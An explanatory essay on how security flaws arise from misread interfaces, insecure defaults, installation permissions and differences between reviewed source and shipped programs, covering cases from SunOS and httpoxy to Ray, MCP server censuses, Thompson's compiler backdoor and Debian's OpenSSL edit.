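In the SunOS case described by Aslam and colleagues, the failure occurred because two pieces of software interpreted the same word differently. On Unix, exec is a request to the operating system to replace the running program with another. If the new file is a script (a list of commands stored as text), exec starts a program that can carry out the commands, usually a shell, and passes on the words it was given, including the script's name. A shell also accepts options, which are short words beginning with a hyphen. One option starts an interactive session, in which the user can type any command.

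Some scripts ran with their owner's privileges so that ordinary users could perform a specific privileged task. In SunOS 3.2 and earlier, any user could give such a script a second name by creating a link to it, and that name could be identical to the shell option that starts an interactive session. As their specifications required, exec passed the name to the shell and the shell treated it as an option, which gave the user a session with the owner's privileges.

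The developers of exec relied on the shell to treat the word as a name, while the shell's developers assumed that a word with a hyphen was a deliberate instruction. The confusion was harmless as long as scripts ran with the user's own privileges, since users could start such a session themselves anyway. It became dangerous once a script could run with another user's privileges. exec could have passed the name in a form that nobody could mistake for an option, or the shell could have ignored such options when it ran with another user's privileges. The two specifications didn't settle which team should make the change.

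A similar confusion affected thousands of web applications. httpoxy (2016), the disclosure page for a group of flaws also called httpoxy, traces it to two conventions that use the same variable name. CGI, an old standard for how a web server passes a visitor's request to a program, requires the server to turn each of the request's headers (labelled lines of extra information) into an environment variable whose name begins with HTTP_. A header called "Proxy" therefore becomes HTTP_PROXY. By a separate convention, many programs read HTTP_PROXY to find the address of a proxy, an intermediate machine through which they should send their own outgoing requests.

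A shop's website might ask an internal server for prices and include a password in the request. A visitor who sends a Proxy header can make the website send that request, password included, to a machine of the visitor's choice. The attack works only if the site runs under CGI or something like it, uses a library that trusts HTTP_PROXY, and makes an unencrypted request while serving the visitor. The same Go application could be vulnerable under CGI and safe under the related FastCGI, because Go's FastCGI package does not put headers into real environment variables.

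Library authors had assumed that environment variables come from the person who runs the machine. That is normally true of a program started from a command line, but it became false when someone used a library inside a CGI program. The disclosure team notes that this often happens to general-purpose code without its author's involvement. As for CGI, httpoxy describes its treatment of headers as "not a failure or bug".

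Several people had noticed the clash long before 2016. The developers of a Perl library fixed it in March 2001, and curl's developers fixed it in their download tool a month later. Curl's fix relied on the difference between upper and lower case, so it was probably ineffective on Windows, which ignores case in variable names. Ruby's developers avoided the problem in 2012, and people raised it on the mailing lists of two web servers in 2013 and 2015. Still, when an engineer at the retail software company Vend found a live case in 2016, users were asking other projects to add support for HTTP_PROXY. According to httpoxy, the problem persisted because no team had publicized its finding enough to everyone else who used CGI. Each team had fixed only its own component, so the unsafe combination could return whenever somebody wrote a new one.

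The disclosure page lists 14 catalog numbers for the flaw. A language or server received a number if it presented the header in a way that applications could not distinguish from a real setting. An application received one if it could have distinguished the two but used the header's value anyway. The quickest repair for operators was to delete the Proxy header from every incoming request. This was safe because no standard defines that header, and it protected every program behind the server without changing any of them.

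### A protection that stopped working

An update to one program can also remove something another depends on. In 2018, Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, found that strangers could upload a script through the popular plugin jQuery File Upload and then run it on the server. The plugin's developer, Sebastian Tschan, could not reproduce the problem. They found the reason only when they compared their test machines, as Cashdollar recounts in Security Boulevard's *Having The Security Rug Pulled Out From Under You* (2018).

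The plugin accepted files of every type. Tschan had included a settings file called .htaccess in the upload folder to stop the web server Apache from running scripts there. Administrators can choose whether Apache applies such files. From version 2.3.9, released in November 2010, Apache ignored them by default instead of applying them, a change Covener records in *Make the hardcoded default for AllowOverride match the default config*. Tschan admits in a comment titled *Author of jQuery File Upload here* to never having checked the default, because Tschan's own servers had always had .htaccess support switched on.

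Apache's developers had good reasons to change the default, because looking for a settings file in every folder slows a server down and these files let users overrule the administrator. Duo's *Applications Using Apache htaccess at Risk for Attacks* gives the example of a university server with thousands of student accounts, where one student could use .htaccess to get around a ban on running PHP scripts. The new default prevented this, but it also left the plugin's upload folder unprotected.

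Whether upgrading Apache broke the plugin depended on the server's configuration, so someone had to look at that configuration to find out whether a particular server was exposed. Duo calls the setting new, but according to Covener it already existed and only its built-in default changed. A server explicitly configured to allow .htaccess presumably continued to apply it after an upgrade. The title of Covener's change also shows that Apache's standard configuration file already set the server to ignore .htaccess, so some new installations may have ignored it even before 2010.

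Apache had documented the new default, but none of the security professionals Cashdollar asked, who had used the server for some twenty years, knew about it. Tschan fixed the flaw in October 2018 by making the plugin accept only images by default, a protection that doesn't depend on how Apache handles .htaccess. By then other programmers had made about 7,800 copies or variants of the project. Cashdollar had confirmed the flaw in a thousand of them and found only 10 or 15 whose developers had removed the dangerous code. Any other PHP application that relied on .htaccess for protection could have the same problem, even if it used none of Tschan's code.

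### Secure parts, insecure whole

These surprises can occur even when specifications are precise. Daryl McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that connecting components can be unsafe even if each has a precise security guarantee.

The guarantee in question is noninterference, which concerns systems that handle both secret and public information. In its original form, by Goguen and Meseguer, it requires that if one removes all the secret inputs from a run, the public outputs stay exactly the same. A person who sees only the public side then learns nothing about the secret inputs. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, point out that this makes sense only when the inputs fully determine the outputs.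 Many real systems also depend on timing or chance, and for them McCullough used a generalized version:

*For every possible run and every possible sequence of secret inputs, there is a possible run with those secret inputs and with the same public inputs and outputs as the original run.*

A simplified version of McCullough's counterexample uses two machines, L and R, that count messages. Each can receive secret messages and can send any number of them at random. When a public stop signal arrives, each machine reports whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. Because the number sent is random, any secret input could have led to either report.

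Each machine is secure by itself. Suppose L announces "odd". L could have received any number of messages and sent however many made the total odd, so the announcement reveals nothing about what came in.

When L and R are connected, each sends its messages to the other. Only L still receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count every message that passes between them, but only L counts the messages from outside.

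| Secret messages from outside | Messages between L and R | L announces | R announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Even | Even |
| 0 | 5 | Odd | Odd |
| 3 | 4 | Odd | Even |
| 3 | 5 | Even | Odd |

The announcements differ exactly when the number of messages from outside is odd. When they differ, anyone who reads both therefore knows that at least one secret message has arrived, which they could not learn from either announcement alone.

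The guarantee fails because it relied on L being free to send one message more or one fewer, which made L's announcement harmless. Once R receives those messages, an extra one also changes R's announcement, so an alternative sequence of events that is consistent with L's output is no longer consistent with R's.

McCullough proposed a stronger property called restrictiveness. Roughly, if a secret input arrives immediately before a public one, a machine must be able to keep its public behavior the same without sending extra secret messages between the two. L does not satisfy this, because a secret message that arrives just before the stop signal changes L's count, and L has no chance to send another message to hide the change. The benefit of restrictiveness, as McCullough (1990) states in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, is that restrictive systems connected to one another form a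 system that is also restrictive.

*The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and gave a way to preserve it when there is. If there were no loop between the machines, so that L sent messages to R but R's messages went elsewhere, L would not count R's random messages, and those messages would again hide what R had received.

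McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, describes a simpler property, separability, that is also preserved when systems are connected with feedback. It requires that any secret history, outputs included, be compatible with any public history. L is not separable, because its secret history determines whether it outputs "odd" or "even". Separability also rules out systems in which public events influence secret ones, such as a secret report that draws on public news, and many useful systems need that influence.

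McCullough's theorem implies that proving a property of each component in the SunOS and httpoxy cases would not have been enough, unless that property is preserved when the components are connected. Neither case is an example of the theorem, since nobody had proved noninterference for the components and the vulnerabilities came from misread words.

McLean also describes how a system can lose generalized noninterference before it is connected to any other. A specification often permits several behaviors, and a programmer normally satisfies it by choosing one, but generalized noninterference can depend on the others remaining possible. L's specification lets it send any number of messages, so a programmer might write a version that always sends exactly two. The specification allows every run of that version, but because two is even, the announcement now shows whether L received an odd or even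 number of secret messages.

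## Installation permissions and default settings

The person who installs a program makes choices that its specification leaves open, often without noticing. These include who may change the files the program loads and who may connect to it over a network. If the person doesn't choose, the defaults set by the packager or the operating system apply.

### Folders that other people can change

Most Windows programs keep part of their code in separate files called DLLs (dynamic-link libraries). A program usually identifies a DLL by name, and Windows searches a list of folders until it finds a file with that name. When someone types a command, Windows searches for it in much the same way, using a list of folders called PATH.

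Suppose several employees share a machine on which the file viewer runs as administrator, and ordinary users can write to the viewer's folder. An employee could then gain the administrator's privileges as follows:

1. The viewer starts and asks for a DLL by name.
2. Windows looks in the viewer's own folder first.
3. The employee has already put a different file there under the expected name.
4. Windows loads that file, because it goes by the name and not by who wrote the file.
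5. The code in the file runs as part of the viewer, and therefore as administrator.

The viewer and Windows both worked as designed, and the employee used a permission that the installation had granted. The mistake is in the folder's permissions. An administrator can correct them, or run the viewer under an ordinary account so that a planted file gives an attacker much less access.

Until July 2021, the Windows installer for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, did not restrict the installation folder tightly enough (CVE-2021-22921). Under some conditions, an ordinary user could plant a DLL there, or a program that other people would start through PATH. A new folder in Windows normally inherits its permissions from the folder that contains it. Ordinary users cannot write to Program Files, where most software is installed, but they can usually create folders at the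 top level of the disk. Someone who installs a program outside Program Files may therefore leave its folder writable by ordinary users without realizing it.

The Node.js developers changed the installer so that it set stricter permissions itself. Within days they had to publish another version, because the new installer did not work properly on non-English versions of Windows. It had referred to a group of users by its English name, on the false assumption that Windows does not translate that name.

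OpenSSL, the cryptographic library involved in the weak router keys, had a related flaw, CVE-2019-1552. The library loads its settings and trusted certificates from a folder whose path is built into it. On Unix this folder was inside /usr/local, where normally only an administrator can write. Some Windows versions kept the Unix path, which Windows interprets as C:\usr\local. Most Windows machines have no such folder, and any user can usually create it. An ordinary user could therefore place settings there that made OpenSSL load extra code, and a privileged program that used the library would run that code.

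OpenSSL's developers rated the flaw low severity because it affected few installations. In September 2019 they changed the default folder in their two newer series, 1.1.0 and 1.1.1. For the older 1.0.2 series they only added a warning to the documentation, so anyone who built that version for Windows without reading the warning could still use the unsafe folder.

Both flaws matter mainly on machines where some users have fewer rights than others. On a home computer whose only user is the administrator, they give that person no additional rights, but malicious software running without administrator rights could still exploit them.

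### Defaults that admit strangers

A careless network setting can admit people who have no account on the machine. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 148 later papers on safe defaults and found that most start from products that grant access by default. Internet-connected household devices are the most common example. Many cameras and routers came with the same password on every unit, which gives little protection because the password is in the manual. Criminals built the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked machines discovered in 2016, from such devices. Ruohonen suggests that manufacturers generate a different password for each device and print it on a sticker underneath.

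Newer products have also shipped with unsafe default settings. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that lets an AI model act on its user's computer and accounts. The security company SecurityScorecard found that it listened on every network interface by default, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. An attacker who took over an installation could reach everything the agent could, including saved passwords and the user's messaging accounts. At least 12,812 of the exposed installations could be taken over, mostly because they ran old versions with known flaws.

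An insecure default can be hard to tell from an operator's mistake. In 2026 the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed DCGM Exporter without a login. The tool, made by the chip maker NVIDIA, reports the temperature, workload and errors of graphics processors. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages that an attacker could use to make the tool run out of memory and crash. Lava's researchers at first blamed the operators for these pages, but then found them in NVIDIA's official container when they ran it with its default settings (Help Net Security, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, 2026). NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin in July 2026.

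The operators still had some responsibility because they had put the monitoring tool on a public network. Some of the servers belonged to customers of cloud companies. Voltage Park, one of these companies, confirmed that its customers had installed all the exposed copies of DCGM Exporter found on its machines. Its security team contacted those customers.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python and machine-learning work over many computers. Users send code to its job service, which runs it. The service did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on those computers. Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered this in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since that September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*.

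The flaw entered the public catalog that November with four others, which Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, had already fixed. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls the reports "bugs" and not vulnerabilities because Ray's main purpose is to run whatever code its users send. Anyscale did not consider the missing login even a bug. According to Plushcap's summary of the statement, also titled *Update on Ray CVEs*, Anyscale regarded it as a design decision because the security boundary was supposed to lie outside the cluster, the group of computers running Ray. The company still planned to add a login as an extra layer of defense.

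Anyscale was in effect stating an environment assumption, that everyone who can reach Ray is allowed to run any code on it. Ray is secure wherever that is true. Anyscale had told users this. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is marked "Disputed" and records the company's position that the documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks. The catalog's rules, described earlier, allow an exemption for insecure defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. Anyscale could reasonably claim that exemption.

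Many installations did not meet the assumption. Oligo, a security company, made the attacks widely known in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a new campaign by a criminal group called TeamPCP, which researchers observed around December 25, 2025. The group's software searched large parts of the internet for exposed Ray control pages and several other badly configured services, installed itself, and used each captured machine to search for more. The group stole data, extorted its victims and used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. It used known methods and relied heavily on common misconfigurations. The article does not give the number of captured machines that ran Ray.

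Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, cast doubt on whether a closed network protects Ray. Developers often run Ray on their own computers, where strangers cannot connect to it directly, but a malicious web page could make a browser on the same computer pass requests to Ray. Ray's developers had tried to block browser requests by checking how each request identified its sender, but the check did not work reliably for Firefox and Safari. The flaw became public in November 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since reported that attackers are exploiting it and given federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*.

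Version 2.52.0 of Ray fixed the browser flaw and let operators require a token, a secret that works like a password. Operators have to know about this option and turn it on. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, the original entry, was still marked as disputed in October 2026, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

The attacks show that the documentation failed to keep many users from exposing Ray, and by late 2023 Anyscale had good reason to expect this. They do not prove that Anyscale used the wrong word, because people can misuse a product that works as documented. Ray cannot detect whether its network is closed, but it could require a token until an operator turns this requirement off. Changing that setting seems a small inconvenience for operators of closed networks, given that anyone who reaches an unprotected installation can run code on it.

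### Counting insecure settings

Researchers measure insecure settings either by searching source code for risky lines or by contacting machines over the internet. The results can differ widely, even for the same kind of software.

*Same Name, Different Server* reports a census of tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, based on their source code. The public registry listed 21,643 of these servers in August 2026, and the census covered the 14,353 whose code was available. A program searched the code for 31 patterns, and one person then examined 42 matches for each kind of weakness to see how many were real problems.

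For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of the 42 matches were real. The program had flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%, and multiplying that percentage by 30/42 gives a corrected rate of 6.83%. The table shows the same correction for other weaknesses.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Real problems in sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
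| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Excessive authority | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Badly stored secrets | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |

An unpinned dependency refers to another package without specifying its version, so two people who install the same server may get different code. In command injection, a program treats someone's input as a command, as uux did. The raw count overstated command injection by a factor of about six and excessive authority by a factor of about four. A simple pattern can identify a line that opens every network interface, but finding out whether a stranger's input ever reaches a command requires following it through the rest of the program.

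The corrected figures are probably slightly too low, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add problems the program missed. They also depend on one person's judgment. The census did not contact any running servers, so 6.83% is the share of servers whose code contains such a setting, not the share of installations that strangers can reach. An operator may have put the server behind a firewall or changed the setting.

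In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for running servers by collecting 28,715 candidates from search engines that index internet-connected devices and sending each an MCP greeting. Of the 7,973 that answered correctly, 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a login.

This figure is about six times the census figure, but the two are compatible. Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that answer over the internet, while many servers in the registry are meant to run on the user's own computer, where a login is less important. The census also looked for lines that open a server up or switch its login off, and there may be no such line if the programmer never wrote a login. The original version of the standard, from November 2024, encouraged leaving logins out by not requiring remote servers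 to authenticate anyone. A revision in March 2025 introduced a mandatory framework for logins.

The 40.55% figure does not measure harm either. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without a login, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which gave strangers access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Both kinds of server had returned the same kind of response in the initial scan.

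Cloud storage raises the same problem. Customers of Amazon's S3 service keep files in "buckets", and anyone who knows or guesses a bucket's name can test whether it is open. Continella and colleagues examined 240,461 buckets in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (2018) and found exposed private data, as well as buckets in which strangers could replace files that websites were using. Open write access is much better evidence of a mistake than open read access, because a publicly readable bucket may hold the pictures for a public website, but hardly any owner wants strangers to change the files.

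Someone scanning from outside usually cannot learn the owner's policy, or whether the owner chose a setting or kept the default. Lava had to install NVIDIA's software to find that out. The scan misses machines behind a firewall, which people inside the organization may still be able to reach. It also does not show file permissions, so it would have missed the Node.js and OpenSSL folders.

The number of exposed machines researchers find depends on how they identify the software. SecurityScorecard first found 24,034 OpenClaw installations by searching for the title of the control page. By the end of its investigation, it had found 40,214 by searching for the page's browser icon. Some of the increase came from new installations that appeared during the investigation, so readers can't tell from the two counts how many the first method missed.

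OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, ranks misconfiguration second in its 2025 list of the ten leading risks to web applications, up from fifth in 2021. The list is based mainly on test results that companies donated for millions of applications. An application counts once for each kind of weakness, however often the weakness occurs in it. On average, 3% of the applications tested for a particular kind of misconfiguration had it. The applications were not a random sample, and the rank also depends on how OWASP groups weaknesses into categories. The rise to second place is reasonable evidence that testers often find misconfigurations, but it does not show how many break-ins they cause.

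### When AI writes the settings

People increasingly ask AI models to write the files that set up cloud servers, networks and storage. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, quoted earlier, takes its figures of over 90% for deployment and under 10% for security from *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Both figures need some explanation.

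Zhang and colleagues gave six models 153 descriptions of systems to build on Amazon's cloud and tried to deploy the resulting files. Only about 25% worked on the first attempt. The models then received error messages and tried again, which raised the average to about 75% after 15 rounds. Two models, both versions of Claude, passed 90% this way. The other four passed 90% only when a cloud engineer, who could consult a working solution, also told them what to correct, which took up to 25 rounds.

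The security figure is strict in a different way, because a file that breaks even one rule counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov, a tool that compares such files with a list of security rules, on the files that could be deployed. On average the files satisfied 75.3% of the individual rules, but only 8.4% of the files satisfied every rule that applied to them. A file with a 75.3% chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine about 8% of the time (0.753⁹). Real checks are not independent, but the calculation shows how few files can pass every rule even when the average score on individual rules is fairly good.

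A failed rule does not always mean that a stranger can get in, and one serious failure can matter more than ten small ones. The 8.4% also covers only files written by AI, so it does not show that people do better. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are old, and newer ones may have improved. Still, deployment errors gave the models something to correct, whereas an insecure file that deploys successfully produces no error message, so nothing prompts a security check if the process stops at the first successful deployment.

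A count of misconfigurations can include some that the researcher's own setup caused, as happened in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*. A coding assistant wrote each of six web applications twice, once from a request that described only what the application should do and once from a request that added a list of security requirements. Of the 75 confirmed findings in these 12 programs, 48 were misconfigurations. The researcher's container ran as root and listened on all interfaces. Because the study counts each kind of problem once per program, these two settings can account for at most 24 of the 48. Missing security headers, which neither request had mentioned, account for some of the others.

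Comparing the two requests is more informative because both used the same container. The plain request led to 51 findings and the request with security requirements led to 24. All 13 findings rated critical or high came from the plain request. They included two applications that the assistant had left in debug mode, which is meant for programmers and can reveal a program's inner workings to visitors. The assistant wrote that setting itself, and it avoided the problem when the request told it to disable debug modes.

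This was a small study with one attempt per version, so chance may explain part of the difference. It also provides little evidence of how well AI writes deployment settings, because the researcher supplied the most important ones. The study by Zhang and colleagues addresses that question more directly.

### Operators or makers?

People who hold operators responsible point out that only operators know their own security policy. No default can suit both a museum that publishes its scans and a company that keeps its payroll private. A maker also has to consider customers who care more about convenience. *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (Stöckle, Grobauer and Pretschner, 2020) compared Windows systems in their default configuration with more than 2,000 rules from independent security guides. The defaults satisfied 17.7% of the rules on average. Organizations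 with strict security needs therefore have to change many settings themselves. The guides are written for such organizations, so the result does not mean that the defaults are insecure for most people.

Locked-down defaults can also do harm. Ruohonen cites a healthcare study in which staff sometimes had to bypass access controls to save a patient's life. According to another paper in the review, it is doubtful that anyone can design a secure default in advance for every possible use.

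The case for holding makers responsible is that operators are unlikely to notice a default that is too permissive. Someone wrongly denied access complains, but excess access doesn't stop anything from working, so nobody has a reason to check the settings. A maker who corrects the default also protects every new installation, while thousands of operators would each have to discover the problem themselves.

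Many operators won't change default settings, according to the limited evidence on why people misconfigure systems. Stöckle and colleagues cite a survey in which operators named lack of knowledge as the main cause of misconfiguration. Papers that Ruohonen reviewed suggest that people also keep defaults because they fear that a change will break something, or because they take the default as a recommendation. In one study, 83.2% of students had never changed their passwords. But another found that people frequently changed the default settings of their wireless networks, and Ruohonen describes many of the field's claims about human behavior as closer to folklore than to tested knowledge. Operators cannot easily protect themselves by choosing popular software either. In the MCP census, a project's number of user stars had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses in its code.

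A safe default does not help if programmers turn it off. *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications* (Islam, Rahaman and colleagues, 2020) examined 28 applications that used Spring Security, a package that handles logins and blocks common attacks on Java programs. Eight were real and 20 were demonstrations. By default the package prevents cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Programmers had switched this protection off in 17 of the 28, including six of the eight real applications.

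Islam and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why programmers disable the protection. It gives each user a secret token, which Spring Security hides from the scripts that run on a web page. Popular tools for building web pages need to read the token and report errors when they can't, so programmers disable the protection to stop the errors. They could instead have changed a single setting to let the page's own scripts read the token. Disabling the protection is not always dangerous, because some applications identify users in a way that this attack cannot exploit, so the figure of 17 counts disabled protections, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

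The study also counted five other insecure practices, such as storing passwords in plain text. Islam and colleagues state that these practices were proportionally more common in the demonstrations, but their counts show nearly equal rates. All six practices together occur 24 times in the eight real applications (3.0 per application) and 57 times in the 20 demonstrations (2.9 per application). The sample is too small and selective for general conclusions, but it gives no reason to think that only beginners' examples have these problems.

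The makers of Spring Security had chosen a safe default, but programmers found it easier to remove the protection than to adapt it. Makers should therefore also be responsible for providing a clear error message and an easy way to make a narrow exception. Otherwise, a safe default mostly delays the mistake from installation until the first error message appears. If an operator removes the whole protection even though the maker has provided both, it is fair to blame the operator.

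The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from December 2027, makes manufacturers partly responsible for default settings by requiring products with digital elements to come "with a secure by default configuration". That should count against a shared password or an unnecessary open port. The rule's effect on a program like Ray is less clear, because a manufacturer could argue that a product intended only for closed networks is secure by default on those networks.

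## Differences between the reviewed source and the shipped program

A manufacturer can choose safe defaults, pay experts to review the source code, and still ship a program that differs from the one they reviewed. Code reviewers usually assume that the two match. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) lists the minimum checks that the US standards agency NIST recommends to developers. It assumes a correct compiler and a reliable machine, and it leaves out methods for protecting compilation and the supply chain, meaning the people and systems that handle a program between its author and its user.

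### A compiler that inserts a backdoor

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) explained how a program could contain a backdoor (a hidden way in) that appears in no source file. He started with a harmless oddity of the compiler for the programming language C. The compiler was itself written in C, so each version had to compile the next.

Suppose developers want their C compiler to accept \v as a name for the vertical tab, a control character with the number 11. The existing compiler does not recognize \v, so they write 11 in the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler recognizes \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but each compiled compiler inserts it into the next one.

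A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password known to Thompson.
2. A second change made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the result. This part was based on a self-reproducing program, which prints an exact copy of its own source.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source and installed the resulting compiler.
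4. Thompson then removed both changes from the source.

Compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produces another compiler that inserts the backdoor into login. A reviewer could read every line of both programs' source without finding the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. The same trick would work in other programs that process programs, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

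That conclusion is right about source code, but the compiler's binary still contains the extra instructions, and someone who examines it might find them. The trick also depends on the compiler recognizing two particular programs, so a thorough rewrite of either might defeat it. Under Krsul's rule about assumptions that programmers have to take for granted, the vulnerability is in the compiler, not in login.

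### An optimizer that removes an erasure

A compiler with no malicious code or bugs can also make a program less secure. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives the example of a function that reads a password, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from it, overwrites the password with zeros and returns only the hash. The programmer added the zeros so that nobody could later find the password in the computer's memory.

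A compiler's optimizer removes useless work to make programs faster. Suppose a function hashes a password and then overwrites the password with zeros to clear it from memory. Because the program never reads the zeros, the optimizer removes the instruction that writes them. The function still returns the right hash, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker might get it through another flaw in the program or from a memory dump (a saved copy of the memory). GCC, a widely used C compiler, does this by default when a programmer turns on optimization.

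Researchers had formally proved this optimization correct. To explain how both things can be true, D’Silva and colleagues define correctness relative to an observer. Let obs(r) be what the observer sees of a run r. A compiler is correct for that observer if:

*For every run r of the source program there is a run r′ of the compiled program with obs(r) = obs(r′), and the same is true in the other direction.*

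If one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3, an observer who sees only the final y cannot tell them apart, because y is 6 in both, but an observer who sees x can. Proofs of compiler correctness usually assume an idealized machine where a function's private data vanishes when the function ends. On a real machine, the data often remains in memory. An observer who can read that memory finds zeros after the source program runs and the password after the compiled program runs, so the optimization is no longer correct for that observer.

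Other optimizations cause similar problems. A programmer may make two branches of a program do the same amount of arithmetic so that nobody can learn a secret by timing them. The optimizer may then simplify one branch, which restores the timing difference.

Compiler writers cannot add an exact test for leaks. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether removing useless writes has caused a new leak, although checking that a compiler has removed them correctly is computationally easy. They offer an approximate method that never permits a new leak but sometimes keeps a write that the compiler could safely have removed.

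Programmers can use erasing functions that tell the compiler not to remove the write, but even these can fail. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu et al., 2023) describes a case in the Linux kernel's random number code. The developers replaced an ordinary erasure with a protected one, then had to repair the protected version twice, once because of GCC and once because of another compiler, Clang.

### Checks that relied on undefined behavior

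Optimizers also remove security checks that rely on operations whose results the C standard leaves undefined. Programmers are supposed to avoid these operations. One is signed overflow, when a calculation with ordinary integers gives a result too large to store. On many machines the result wraps around to a negative number, so a programmer might test for overflow by checking whether x + 10 is less than x. But the compiler may assume that overflow never occurs, which would make the check always false, so it deletes the test.

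This is a coding fault because the programmer relied on behavior that the language does not guarantee, and a reviewer who knows the standard can find it in the source. In the password function, by contrast, every instruction has a defined meaning, but the standard has no rule about what remains in memory. An expert may recognize that the compiler could remove the erasure, but has to inspect the compiled program to find out whether it did.

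Xu and colleagues examined 4,827 reports and patches from GCC, Clang and the Linux kernel, and confirmed 122 security bugs that formally correct optimizations had introduced. In 95 of them, the compiler had made an assumption that conflicted with the source code, most commonly that the code contained no undefined behavior. The other 27 involved properties that the language's rules don't cover, and 21 of these exposed sensitive data.

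These counts do not show how common each kind is in practice. Only 2 of the 68 bugs from the compilers' own bug trackers exposed sensitive data in this way, compared with 19 of the 54 from Linux patches. Xu and colleagues suggest that programmers already know that compilers remove code that erases data, and don't bother to report it.

The source code of the overflow test is incorrect, because the compiler followed a public rule that lets it assume the absence of undefined behavior. Xu and colleagues would probably still resist calling the test a plain coding fault. They surveyed 62 programmers and found that many did not know this rule, so they consider it unrealistic to expect people to follow it. This is a good argument for better warnings and safer compiler settings.

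### Debian's change to OpenSSL

Packagers sometimes edit the source before they compile it. In September 2006 Debian released a version of OpenSSL with an edit that removed nearly all the randomness from its random number generator, and nobody reported the problem until May 2008.

OpenSSL gathers unpredictable data in a pool and computes random numbers from it. Its developers also deliberately mixed in memory that the program had not yet filled, in case the leftover contents were unpredictable. Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory, reported this as a likely mistake. The package's maintainer at Debian wanted to stop the warnings, which came from two nearly identical lines of code. One line was unnecessary, but the other added to the pool all the data that programs supplied, including the real randomness from the operating system.

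The maintainer knew that this code was unfamiliar and asked OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, quotes the reply of an apparent OpenSSL developer, who favored removing them "if it helps with debugging". One reader objected that this was not permission to change the version people would use. Cox had not read the exchange that way but conceded that this reading was possible, and took the confusion as further evidence that a mailing list is no substitute for code review. A reviewer who had seen the old and new files side by side would probably have caught the mistake.

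After the edit, the main input that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program. It had 32,767 possible values, so an affected machine could generate only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. According to the Debian Wiki, results differed between three classes of processor, making 98,301 possible streams of random numbers in all. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) estimates that an attacker could generate all the possible key pairs in hours to days, then look up the private key for any weak public key.

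Ordinary tests were unlikely to find this because, as with the routers' weak keys, the problem appeared only when people compared keys from different runs. OpenSSL still counted the discarded data as randomness, so it never reported a shortage. Cox points out that including the process ID helped hide the mistake, because without it every run would have produced the same keys and someone would have noticed much sooner.

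This case is hard to classify. A reviewer would have been right to approve OpenSSL's original source, which was sound in this respect. Debian's edit introduced the flaw, in source that anyone could have read. The edit is best described as a coding fault in Debian's version, since a packager who changes a program's instructions is programming. For users, though, the flaw was a difference between the source that OpenSSL's experts had written and the program on users' machines. OpenSSL's developers also deserve some of the blame, both for the careless reply and for code that made an essential line look dispensable.

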